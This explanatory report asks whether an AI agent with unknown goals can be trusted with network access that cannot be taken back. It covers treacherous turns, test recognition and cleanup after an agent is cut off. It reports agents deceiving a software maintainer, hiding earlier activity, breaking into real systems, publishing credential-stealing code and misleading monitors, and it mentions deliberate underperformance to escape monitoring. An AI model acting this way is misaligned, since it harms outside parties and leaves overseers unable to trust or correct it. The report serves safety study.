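# Whether an AI with unknown goals can be trusted with network access that cannot be taken back

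## The question and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act. Besides returning text like a chatbot, it can browse websites, run programs, send messages and spend money. Several companies now sell agents that work around the clock with open network access, so they can exchange data with any address on the internet. Nobody can yet verify what aims an agent will pursue in every situation, and this access can be hard or impossible to take back. Whether people can reasonably trust an agent under these conditions is a question for computer security and research on AI behaviour, and it goes back to older arguments about keeping a powerful AI in isolation.

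Suppose a wholesaler hands its purchasing to an AI agent. The company gives the agent an email address, logins for a dozen supplier sites, a payment card and an internet connection, and tells it to keep the shelves full and the costs down. Staff check little besides the monthly totals. After six months the totals are good, and the owner wants to know whether she can keep relying on the agent, perhaps with a larger budget. She has logs of some of what it did, but she cannot tell from the software what its goals are. She is also unsure what would happen if she switched it off, because it has opened accounts, agreed to deliveries and set up programs on rented servers.

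Similar products are already on sale. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI presented Dots, a line of personal agents. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, connects to more than 4,000 apps and works towards its assigned goals at all hours. A Dot without a task does background research, during which OpenAI restricts it to reading. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that owners can also set rules that allow some actions, hold others for approval and block the rest. The wholesaler in the example has allowed nearly every action.

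### Models, agents and credentials

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers fixed by training. These numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone with the file that holds them and enough computers can run the model. Each running copy is an instance. Many instances can run from the same weights, so the wholesaler's agent can run in several places at once, and ending one instance leaves the weights and every other instance unchanged. From here on, shutdown means ending every instance.

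An agent is more than its model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, write the whole arrangement as

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The harness is the software around the model: it supplies instructions and memory, lists the tools the model may call, handles logins and decides which actions need a person's approval. The environment, for the wholesaler, is a set of live supplier sites and a bank.

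The formula matters for trust because changing any of its four terms produces a different system. Zhu and Cai cite coding agents, whose results changed when researchers redesigned the commands available to the model without changing its weights. A developer's safety tests therefore cover the model in the harness and environment the developer used, and they apply to the wholesaler's arrangement only to the extent that it is similar. The formula also separates ability from power, since a weak model may hold broad permissions and a strong one may hold none.

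Permissions usually take the form of credentials: passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder use an account or service. A service that receives a valid credential accepts the request, whatever its purpose. Some products hide the credential from the model. According to The Indian Express, Dots sign in with saved passwords that the model never sees. This makes the password less likely to leak, but the agent still acts inside the account after login.

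An agent with a payment card can pay people to do physical tasks it can't do itself, which may extend its reach further than its owner expects. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can search for people, advertise jobs and release payment. A preprint they discuss counted 303 jobs there and attributed 99 of them to automated channels. Jobs on the site included impersonating people and getting around login checks. The count covers one site at one time, so it is weak evidence of how common such hiring is.

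### What persists

Persistent access is access that outlasts a single task. The word "persistent" covers several different things, and Zhu and Cai list six: conversation state, resumable tasks, memory of past episodes, learned skills, lasting changes in the environment, and authority. For the wholesaler, the relevant ones are memory, running tasks and standing authority to act. The agent keeps notes on which suppliers deliver late, a job it set up reorders packaging every Monday, and its card and logins stay valid until somebody cancels them. Deleting the notes does not cancel the card, and the Monday job keeps sending orders even after the card is cancelled, though they may not go through.

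Zhu and Cai treat durable permissions as a different kind of risk from durable memory. An agent with standing authority can keep changing live systems after the policy behind its instructions has changed, or after its actions have begun to affect people nobody had considered. They recommend conditions for renewal, spending limits, a way to revoke permissions, and auditable records.

They also find that the public evidence is much stronger for agents finishing bounded tasks than for agents managing obligations over weeks or months. A widely used measure of ability is the length of task, counted in the time a person would need, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Reaching that rate on tasks worth a day of human work does not show that anyone can leave the model unsupervised for a day, let alone for six months.

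### Three senses of "irreversible"

Access is irreversible in the simplest sense when the connection cannot be cut. The AI's owner can shut down an instance on a computer she controls, but not one running on a stranger's machine, and she cannot revoke a credential she does not know exists.

Even when an agent's network access can be cut immediately, the effects of its actions can remain. Researchers test agents mostly on replica websites and virtual machines that they can restore afterwards. Zhu and Cai observe that on the live internet, sending a message or cancelling a booking changes other people's circumstances. If the wholesaler's agent has emailed the customer list to the wrong supplier, cutting off its access the next morning does not undo the disclosure.

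Access can also become permanent because nobody is willing to turn it off, even though the switch works. The wholesaler may have let its purchasing staff go, and its suppliers may have built their own systems around the agent's orders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, and his co-author make a version of this argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They argue that an AI that reads email and uses the web earns more money than one that does not, so companies will build it into the economy and have far too many interactions to monitor. This argument is based on incentives, not on evidence of what companies do when something goes wrong. But the AI needs no exotic ability for this to happen, and it is probably the most likely way for access to become permanent in an ordinary business.

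These conditions call for different remedies. Better network controls help when a connection is hard to cut, but not when a customer list has leaked or the owner cannot go a week without orders. The conditions also develop over time. Access that the wholesaler could have withdrawn with little disruption in the first week may be irreversible in all three senses by the sixth month, without anyone having decided that it should be.

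### Unknown goals and known misalignment

In this report, "goals" means the stable tendencies that steer a system's behaviour across situations. Whether today's models have goals in any richer sense is disputed, but the practical question depends little on the answer. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

An AI with unknown goals may or may not be misaligned. An owner who knew that her agent was working against her should disconnect it. If she does not know, the agent may be what it seems, and refusing to use it means giving up real benefits. Its good behaviour so far reduces her uncertainty only to the extent that a misaligned agent would have behaved worse.

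Research has often started from this uncertainty. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argue for containment because nobody knows what properties, capabilities and motivations future AGIs (machines with general, human-level intelligence) will have. They reason that prudent developers would test such a system thoroughly before using it. They add that testing a system of human-level intelligence or above may itself be unsafe without isolation, because many possible goals would give the system reasons to tamper with the test or copy itself onto the internet.

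### Trust as warranted reliance

People rely on an agent when they make plans that assume it will do what they expect. In this report, trust means reliance that the evidence warrants, and the more there is to lose, the more evidence is needed. Zhu and Cai propose a similar idea called "justified delegation", which means widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence that its authority has bounds, that someone will detect its failures and that recovery is possible. They offer this as a rule of thumb, not a computable score.

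Warranted reliance differs from a feeling of confidence, which can grow for bad reasons. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) described this risk in their own system, an OpenAI model that answered questions with the help of a web browser. It made false statements less often than the model it was built on, but its answers also looked more authoritative, partly because they came with citations, and the researchers worried that people would rely on them too heavily. Six months of tidy monthly totals could have the same effect on the wholesaler.

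Three things could support trust in the agent: knowing its goals, checking its conduct, and being able to stop it and undo what it has done.

Knowing the agent's goals would be most useful to the owner, because she could then predict its behaviour in new situations. If she knew that it wanted what she wants, she would only have to worry about its competence.

Checks on conduct show what the agent has done, provided that the records are complete and somebody reads them. They also have to allow for honest error. Zhu and Cai note that if an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p^k*. An agent that gets a daily task right 99 times in 100 therefore has about a 16 percent chance (0.99^180) of getting through 180 days without a mistake, so a few errors over six months are no sign of bad aims. The more worrying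 case is an agent with a hidden aim, whose runs may not be independent. It might perform correctly every day until acting differently served that aim, and its record up to that point would look better than that of an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes.

The power to stop an AI and undo its actions limits the damage it can do, whatever its goals turn out to be. A shop owner who knows little about a new cashier's character relies on similar safeguards: she can count the till and dismiss him. Network access that cannot be taken back removes some or all of that power. It also makes checks on the AI less useful, since much of the value of catching misconduct lies in being able to do something about it. Trusting the AI then depends more on knowing its goals, which in this case are unknown.

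### From isolation to connection

Early writers on the subject mostly assumed that nobody would connect an advanced AI to the world before resolving questions like these. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for confining such a system more securely. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm from the system while people benefited from its intelligence. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", which would act on the world only by answering questions, and found considerable challenges in controlling even this narrow design.

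Isolating an AI is difficult partly because isolation makes it less useful. *If Anyone Builds It* repeats an old reply to people who thought a box would be enough: anyone can make an AI harmless by burying its computers under concrete, but then it is useless. If it can talk to even one person, Alice, who carries out its designs for new technology without fully understanding them, it can act in the world through her. The argument is strongest for an AI far more capable than its users, because they could not check its proposals. A purchasing agent's individual orders are easy enough to understand, but the problem in that case is that nobody reviews them.

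Developers connected their models to the web gradually, starting with limited access. In 2021, WebGPT could send a query to Bing, follow a link, search within a page, scroll, go back, quote a passage and stop. It had no logins and could not fill in forms. Its only memory from one step to the next was a written summary, and in the main tests it could take at most 100 actions per question. Nakano and colleagues still devoted a section of their paper to the risks of live access. They wrote that a model able to use forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and that training that rewarded convincing answers would probably reinforce this behavior if the model once stumbled on it. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low because it could do so little, and concluded that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise with their capabilities, "even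 at train time".

The limits were a little looser than they looked, because just following links can have side effects, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. One participant in *At WebGPT*, a forum discussion of the system, explained that under web standards, fetching a page should change nothing, but on many real sites it has logged users out or deleted files.

In 2023 OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT, which let the model call outside services. The World Economic Forum's *ChatGPT’s web search and the path to AI agents* (2023) singled out Code Interpreter, another tool from that year, as a kind of agent because it could pursue a larger goal, such as analysing a dataset, by alternating between reasoning and acting until it was done. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent later operated ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard, working from a picture of the screen. It completed 38.1 percent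 of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, compared with 72.4 percent for people. Zhu and Cai report that OpenAI, in its documentation, considered the agent too unreliable for automating an operating system and recommended human oversight. ChatGPT agent followed in 2025 and combined browsing with running code on a virtual computer.

By August 2026 ChatGPT Work, a paid service, could run code with real internet access, according to a summary on news.baeke.info (2026) of tests by the developer Simon Willison. Dots arrived a month later. In five years the standard product had gone from seven or eight browsing commands to its own always-on computer with saved logins. After a summer of security incidents, however, OpenAI cut live internet access from the training of its most capable models, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. Anthropic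 did the same for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

It is doubtful that the burden of proof rose along with the access. Zhu and Cai examined public evidence up to the end of August 2026 and found that what agents can reach is better documented than whether anyone can verify their work, keep them within their authority or recover from their mistakes. Their review is selective, and developers may hold unpublished evidence. But an owner in the wholesaler's position can rely only on the published evidence and her own logs.

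## Why tests and inspection leave an AI's goals uncertain

Any record of an AI's behaviour fits many goals. The wholesaler's agent has kept the shelves full for six months. It would have done this if it wanted full shelves, if it wanted good monthly totals by any means, or if it wanted a larger budget and had worked out that good totals would get it one. These goals would lead to different behaviour only in situations that the six months did not include, such as a month when honest totals are poor or the week after the larger budget arrives. More months of the same kind would therefore do little to show which goal the agent has.

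### The treacherous turn

Longer observation often helps reveal bad aims, because an agent that has them tends to misbehave eventually. It helps much less if the agent behaves well because of those aims. An AI whose aims conflict with its developers' has a reason to cooperate while they can catch and correct misconduct, since they would retrain it or switch it off. Once they no longer can, that reason disappears and the AI's behaviour may change abruptly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn".

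Researchers say an AI is "scheming" when it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming AI to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks.

A treacherous turn requires considerable ability. The AI must have aims beyond its current task and understand who is watching and how they would respond to misconduct. In 2025 OpenAI had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin seriously harmful scheming, and it treated this as a future risk. The risk still matters for irreversible access, because granting that access could trigger the turn. Every earlier test takes place while people can still cut the connection, so a clean result shows only how the AI behaves under that condition.

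### How much clean tests can prove

A simple calculation shows how far testing can go. Suppose that 5 in every 100 AIs of some type have harmful goals, and that a harmful AI has a 10 percent chance of giving itself away in each test. Harmless AIs always pass. If the tests are independent, a harmful AI passes *n* of them with probability 0.9^n. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability that an AI with *n* clean tests is harmful is

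0.05 × 0.9^n / (0.05 × 0.9^n + 0.95).

After 50 tests, the probability falls from 5 percent to about 0.03 percent, because 0.9^50 is about 0.005. Each further test reduces the remaining probability by roughly a tenth, so a tester could make it as small as she liked by running enough tests.

Now suppose that a fifth of the harmful AIs can tell a test from real use and behave well whenever they are in one. They pass every test. The chance that a harmful AI passes all *n* tests becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^n, which never falls below 0.2. However many tests the AI passes, the probability that it is harmful stays above

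0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) = 0.01 / 0.96,

or about 1 percent.

| Clean tests | Probability of harmful goals if no harmful AI recognises tests | Probability if a fifth of harmful AIs recognise tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 25 | 0.38% | 1.34% |
| 50 | 0.03% | 1.06% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 1.04% |

After 50 clean tests, about 98 percent of the remaining risk comes from AIs that recognise tests. Another thousand tests of the same kind would not reduce that part of the risk.

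These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If half of the harmful AIs recognised tests, the floor would be about 2.6 percent, and if none did, there would be no floor. A harmful AI can also pass without recognising the tests if they all leave out the one situation that brings out its bad behaviour, just as a driver who is dangerous only on ice can pass a driving test in July. In both cases the floor depends on the share of harmful AIs that the tests cannot detect. Testers can lower it by making the tests more realistic or more varied, but running more of the same tests has almost no effect.

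### Whether models can tell that they are in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Many tests of an AI's goals use staged scenarios, which a capable model may recognise. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) cast models as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. The researchers also examined whether the models could distinguish such scenarios from real use.

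A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gives direct evidence that this recognition changes behaviour. The researchers counted "covert actions", meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They then trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. Other researchers had built the more than 180 test situations, so that success would not just reflect familiarity with the training material. Covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

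Some of the thirtyfold reduction in covert actions may have come from the models behaving well because they thought they were being tested, rather than from better aims. The trained models recognised tests more often, so the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to see whether this mattered. Covert actions rose when they removed remarks about being in a test and fell when they added such remarks.

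On conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4 percent to 14.2 percent. OpenAI measured this reduction differently, so it is not directly comparable to the first, and OpenAI does not fully understand why it was smaller. It lists awareness of the test as one possible reason. Ordinary training for ability also made the models more aware of tests, so the problem may grow unintentionally. OpenAI concludes that training against scheming may remove it or teach a model to hide it better, and that the two outcomes look the same to an observer.

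METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has raised similar doubts about Anthropic's assessments. In its review of a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) said the model could in theory do much "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the evaluations making this obvious, though it considered this unlikely. METR (2026) wrote that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results in the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In a second review a month later, METR (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

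By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still calls severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company "very unlikely", but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, adds that Anthropic considers its measures of this awareness imperfect, and that a model could underperform on purpose to escape closer monitoring.

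Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it required no redactions. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes that they doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low. Calling the risk low is a judgment, because the floor in the calculation depends on what share of harmful models would pass these tests, and nobody has measured that share.

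### Searching a model for its objective

If an AI's behaviour cannot show what its goal is, inspectors might look for the goal itself. In 2025 Anthropic tried this on a model in which its own researchers had planted a hidden goal. They trained the model to exploit reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, while appearing well aligned in tests. Four teams then searched for what was wrong with it. According to Datamation's *AI Models Can Now Scheme against Creators, OpenAI Study Reveals*, three teams found the hidden behaviour, but only after gaining access to the training data.

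So skilled people can find a hidden objective, given enough material. It is unclear how far this applies to a model on the market. A planted objective is known to exist, and four searches of one model are little evidence of how often auditors would find an aim that arose by accident. The wholesaler has neither the weights nor the training data of her agent, so she could not commission such a search and would have to rely on the developer having done one.

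Researchers can also check whether a test works by running it on a model they have deliberately corrupted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, or getting a high score by unintended means. It then ran this variant and eight ordinary models through a simplified simulation of a real incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the ordinary models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but the corrupted variant did so in 38 percent of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that a model with that tendency would attack in none of ten runs is less than 1 percent. Tests can therefore be very good at detecting a bad disposition that the model does not hide.

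Current models usually work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text is the most readable evidence of what a model is trying to do, and OpenAI's study of scheming relied on it. OpenAI cautions that this evidence is useful only if training does not reward or penalise what the model writes in its reasoning. A developer who penalises a model for writing down bad intentions may just teach it to leave them out.

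### Agents on the live internet

A model's behaviour in a staged scene is easier to doubt than behaviour with real consequences. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs.

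In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

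Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, which overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate for Mythos 5 is a poor guide to how often it would overstep elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and material that it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. This explains only part of the conduct, because agents overstepped in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

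Because AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled their filters, the developer Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. Those two conditions made the attacks possible. Commercial products keep the filters on, but an owner who gives an agent open internet access still recreates one of the conditions. AISI had not changed the models' training, which was supposed to make them behave decently even without filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because, until then, it had not been clear that models with this training needed that instruction.

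AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI attributes the agent's behavior to a persistent attempt to complete its assigned task.

### What Anthropic found about reasoning and motives

Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems in four incidents during Anthropic's own hacking evaluations. Anthropic discovered the incidents only afterwards, by scanning transcripts, the stored records of its models' runs. In each incident, a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The company later searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

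Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it considered this explanation too generous, and it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now describes two faults, "biased reasoning", which means reading the evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions, and "recklessness", a tendency to continue with a task even when this could do harm.

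Mythos 5 is the clearest example of both. During its exercise, it uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called the internet around it a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the replies the model had received, one at a time and without context, and these instances judged 79 percent of the replies to come from real systems. The model could therefore interpret such evidence, but during the incident it clearly labelled new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, after about 1 percent of its actions.

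Anthropic used resampling to find out what would have changed Mythos 5's conduct. Researchers go back to a point in the transcript, change the evidence or instructions there, and let the model continue. Stronger signs of a real internet, added just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. It went ahead in about 45 percent of continuations regardless. When the researchers stated flatly that the host was live on the public internet, it never used the original route, although it looked for a simulated one in 22 percent of continuations. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90 percent of the time when placed immediately before the next action, and 40 percent of the time when placed three turns earlier.

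The same experiments pointed to different causes in the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which the model acted against the target from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

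A single transcript can make a model seem better-intentioned than it is. In one case, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5 percent of continuations. Such resampling can distinguish between explanations that fit the same transcript, but it requires access to the model and many repetitions, and the owner of a working agent usually has neither.

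Anthropic also looked for differences between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal activity. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, converts this activity at a given point into a paragraph of text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, this text contained a signal that the environment was real. The tool can produce false text, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence. Anthropic has more confidence in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience with them. But it acknowledges that models do not always write down everything they are thinking.

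The answers were also unreliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its replies to an ordinary question, and in 27 percent when it was promised that the reply would stay private. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 percent of cases. Its written reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors into missing the incident.

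The findings about motives are more reassuring, and they deserve as much weight as the misconduct. In each of the seven runs, a single instance was working on its assigned exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it going. When Anthropic replayed the research model's incident and offered the model a legitimate way to end the task, the model accepted every time within four turns of losing its target. This doesn't resemble the behavior of an AI waiting for a chance to pursue a secret long-term aim, which would have had good reason not to draw attention to itself over a hacking exercise.

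The company was assessing its own products, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Its assessment also leaves out the AISI runs, in which the same model did cover up earlier activity and did offer to work with other agents. AISI, too, traces that conduct to the assigned task, so it is evidence that a task can be enough to produce deception, rather than evidence of a hidden aim. The wholesaler's agent could likewise pursue its task, "Keep the shelves full and the costs down", by means that she would reject. Even if she could confirm that the agent had no other goal, she would still need to know what it would do to achieve this one.

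Four incidents are too few to measure a tendency, so Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 percent and 33 percent. These rates probably overstate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the program that ran the exercise actively tried to bring out misbehaviour. In every harmful run the model had written that the situation was fake in some way, and this time it was right. The results also vary by scenario. In a separate set of tests, Mythos 5.1 never tried to get out of a restricted environment, whereas Mythos 5 did so in 59 percent of runs. The later models seem better, but the tests cannot show that they would hold back if the same situation were real.

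None of Anthropic's audits before release had warned of misconduct this severe. The audits had left out important conditions, as the company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

Alignment tests also failed to settle which of two versions of Mythos 5 Anthropic should choose. Only one version had been trained on exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now believes that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

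### Whether anyone could prove an AI harmless

Tests only sample an AI's behaviour. A mathematical proof would cover all of it, but according to a well-known argument, no such proof is possible for a highly intelligent machine. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues base this argument on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). Turing showed that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

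Suppose a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), could always correctly determine whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm if and only if *T* stops, so the checker would also determine whether *T* stops, for every *T* and *I*. Turing showed that no procedure can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

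Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input, and conclude that containing one is impossible in principle. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* made a still broader claim to the public, that controlling such an AI would be "fundamentally impossible".

The proof rules out only a checker that is right about every program. It may still be possible to prove a particular program harmless, and a developer deciding whether to connect an AI has a particular program to consider. A checker could also be allowed to give up on some programs. A cautious one might approve only programs it can prove harmless and block the rest, including many harmless ones.

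The paper's own example, the "busy beaver", shows how much this can matter. A busy beaver is a very small program that does as much as possible before it stops, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 candidates with five internal states had resisted all attempts at proof. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since settled the five-state case, though the general problem remains unsolvable. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops and confirmed every step with proof-checking software. The longest run before stopping is 47,176,870 steps.

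Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can check an arbitrary AI model for alignment, but argue that developers could build AIs from a finite set of operations they have already proved to be aligned. Alignment would then come from the design, so nobody would have to check the finished model for it.

Engineers already use proofs about restricted kinds of program in areas such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues considered this approach but thought it hopeless for a machine that takes the state of the world as its input. They have a strong argument that such proofs would be difficult. The five-state machines start with a blank tape and receive no input, yet their busy beaver value was the first new one to be determined in over 40 years. An agent on the open internet would be harder to analyse because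 it has to deal with whatever strangers send it.

The impossibility proof also assumes that "harm humans" is a ready-made operation in the program. To prove the wholesaler's agent harmless, someone would first have to define harm precisely enough for a proof to begin. Nobody has done this for a large language model, because the models are so large, their surroundings are open-ended and the word "harm" is vague. These obstacles would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

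## What network access leaves behind after it is withdrawn

Cutting off an agent's internet connection prevents future traffic but doesn't undo what earlier traffic changed on other people's computers. Suppose the wholesaler gives up trying to work out her agent's goals and blocks its connection one Tuesday evening. The emails it sent that afternoon are still in other people's inboxes, the accounts it opened still exist, and a supplier is still loading a lorry with Monday's order.

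It may not even prevent all future traffic, because the Monday packaging job runs on a rented server with its own connection.

How much of this the wholesaler can fix depends mostly on who now controls what the agent changed and whether that person knows it needs fixing.

### Effects that outlast the connection

Scheduled jobs are among the easier things to clean up. The wholesaler can delete the packaging job herself or ask the hosting company to close the server, as long as she knows the server exists and which account pays for it. Neither step cancels the orders the job has already placed.

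She can also cancel the logins she gave the agent, because she knows about them. Accounts the agent opened itself are harder to close, because only the service that hosts them can do it, and the service will ask which account to close and why the wholesaler has a say over it. Closing an account doesn't undo what the agent did while logged in, such as giving another user access.

Credentials can also end up in places where their owners are unlikely to look. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that researchers attribute to OpenAI. The agents collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get crime statistics from an FBI site. The statistics were public, so this did little harm, but the agents' requests also left one user's key in a publicly readable web log at Vanderbilt University. The owner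 can replace the key in minutes, but only after learning that it appears in the log of a university with no connection to the matter.

A seller can refund a payment, and a bank may reverse one that the customer disputes. Both need to know the date, the amount and the recipient, and the wholesaler would have to explain why she is disputing a charge on a card she gave to the agent. Getting the money back does not undo any work it paid for.

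Disclosed data is worse, because nobody can make a reader forget it. If the agent sent the customer list to the wrong supplier, the supplier can delete its copy, but the wholesaler must first find out which records went out and who has them, and then take the supplier's word for the deletion. Otherwise she can only limit the damage, for example by warning her customers. Claude Opus 4.7 caused a disclosure like this during one of the hacking exercises described earlier. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model obtained credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The company cannot undo that disclosure by changing its credentials.

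A website's operator can delete text that an agent has posted, once somebody tells them where it is, but by then other people may have read it, acted on it or copied it elsewhere. Code that an agent has placed on other people's machines takes more work to remove, because each owner has to clean their own machine, and to do that properly they need to know when the code ran and what it could reach. A copy of the model's own weights on a stranger's computer would be a more serious case of the same problem.

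The agent may also have persuaded people to do things. Only those people can change course, and they need to find out who they were dealing with and which of its claims were false. If the maintainer in AISI's hacking challenge had given in, the agent's malicious code would have entered the project with a human's approval, and disconnecting the agent would not have removed it. A milder example from ordinary business is a supplier that hires two more drivers because the agent hinted at bigger orders.

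In most of these cases, one person has the record of the effect and a different person could undo it. The wholesaler has the logs, for example, while the supplier has the customer list.

### A package that ran on 15 outside systems

Effects can also spread through people who never dealt with the agent. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during an Anthropic exercise was available for about an hour before the software repository's security systems removed it. Anthropic reports that 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package in that time. One was a scanner at a security company, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent some of the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems. The model did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

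If Anthropic had cut the model's connection a minute after the upload, the package would have stayed public and the 15 installations would probably still have happened. Cutting the connection would have prevented the model from using the stolen credentials, but the credentials would still have left the company.

Removing the package prevented further installations but did not undo the 15 that had already happened. The security company would have to replace its credentials, work out what they gave access to, and check those systems. Someone would also have to deal with the email and repository accounts that the model had registered.

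Anthropic could reconstruct much of this from a transcript of the run. But it did not notify the three organisations its models had broken into until 27 July, and it could not reach one of them. The other two had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic gives no details about the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package, who would also need to know about it before they could check their machines.

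### Five classes of reversibility

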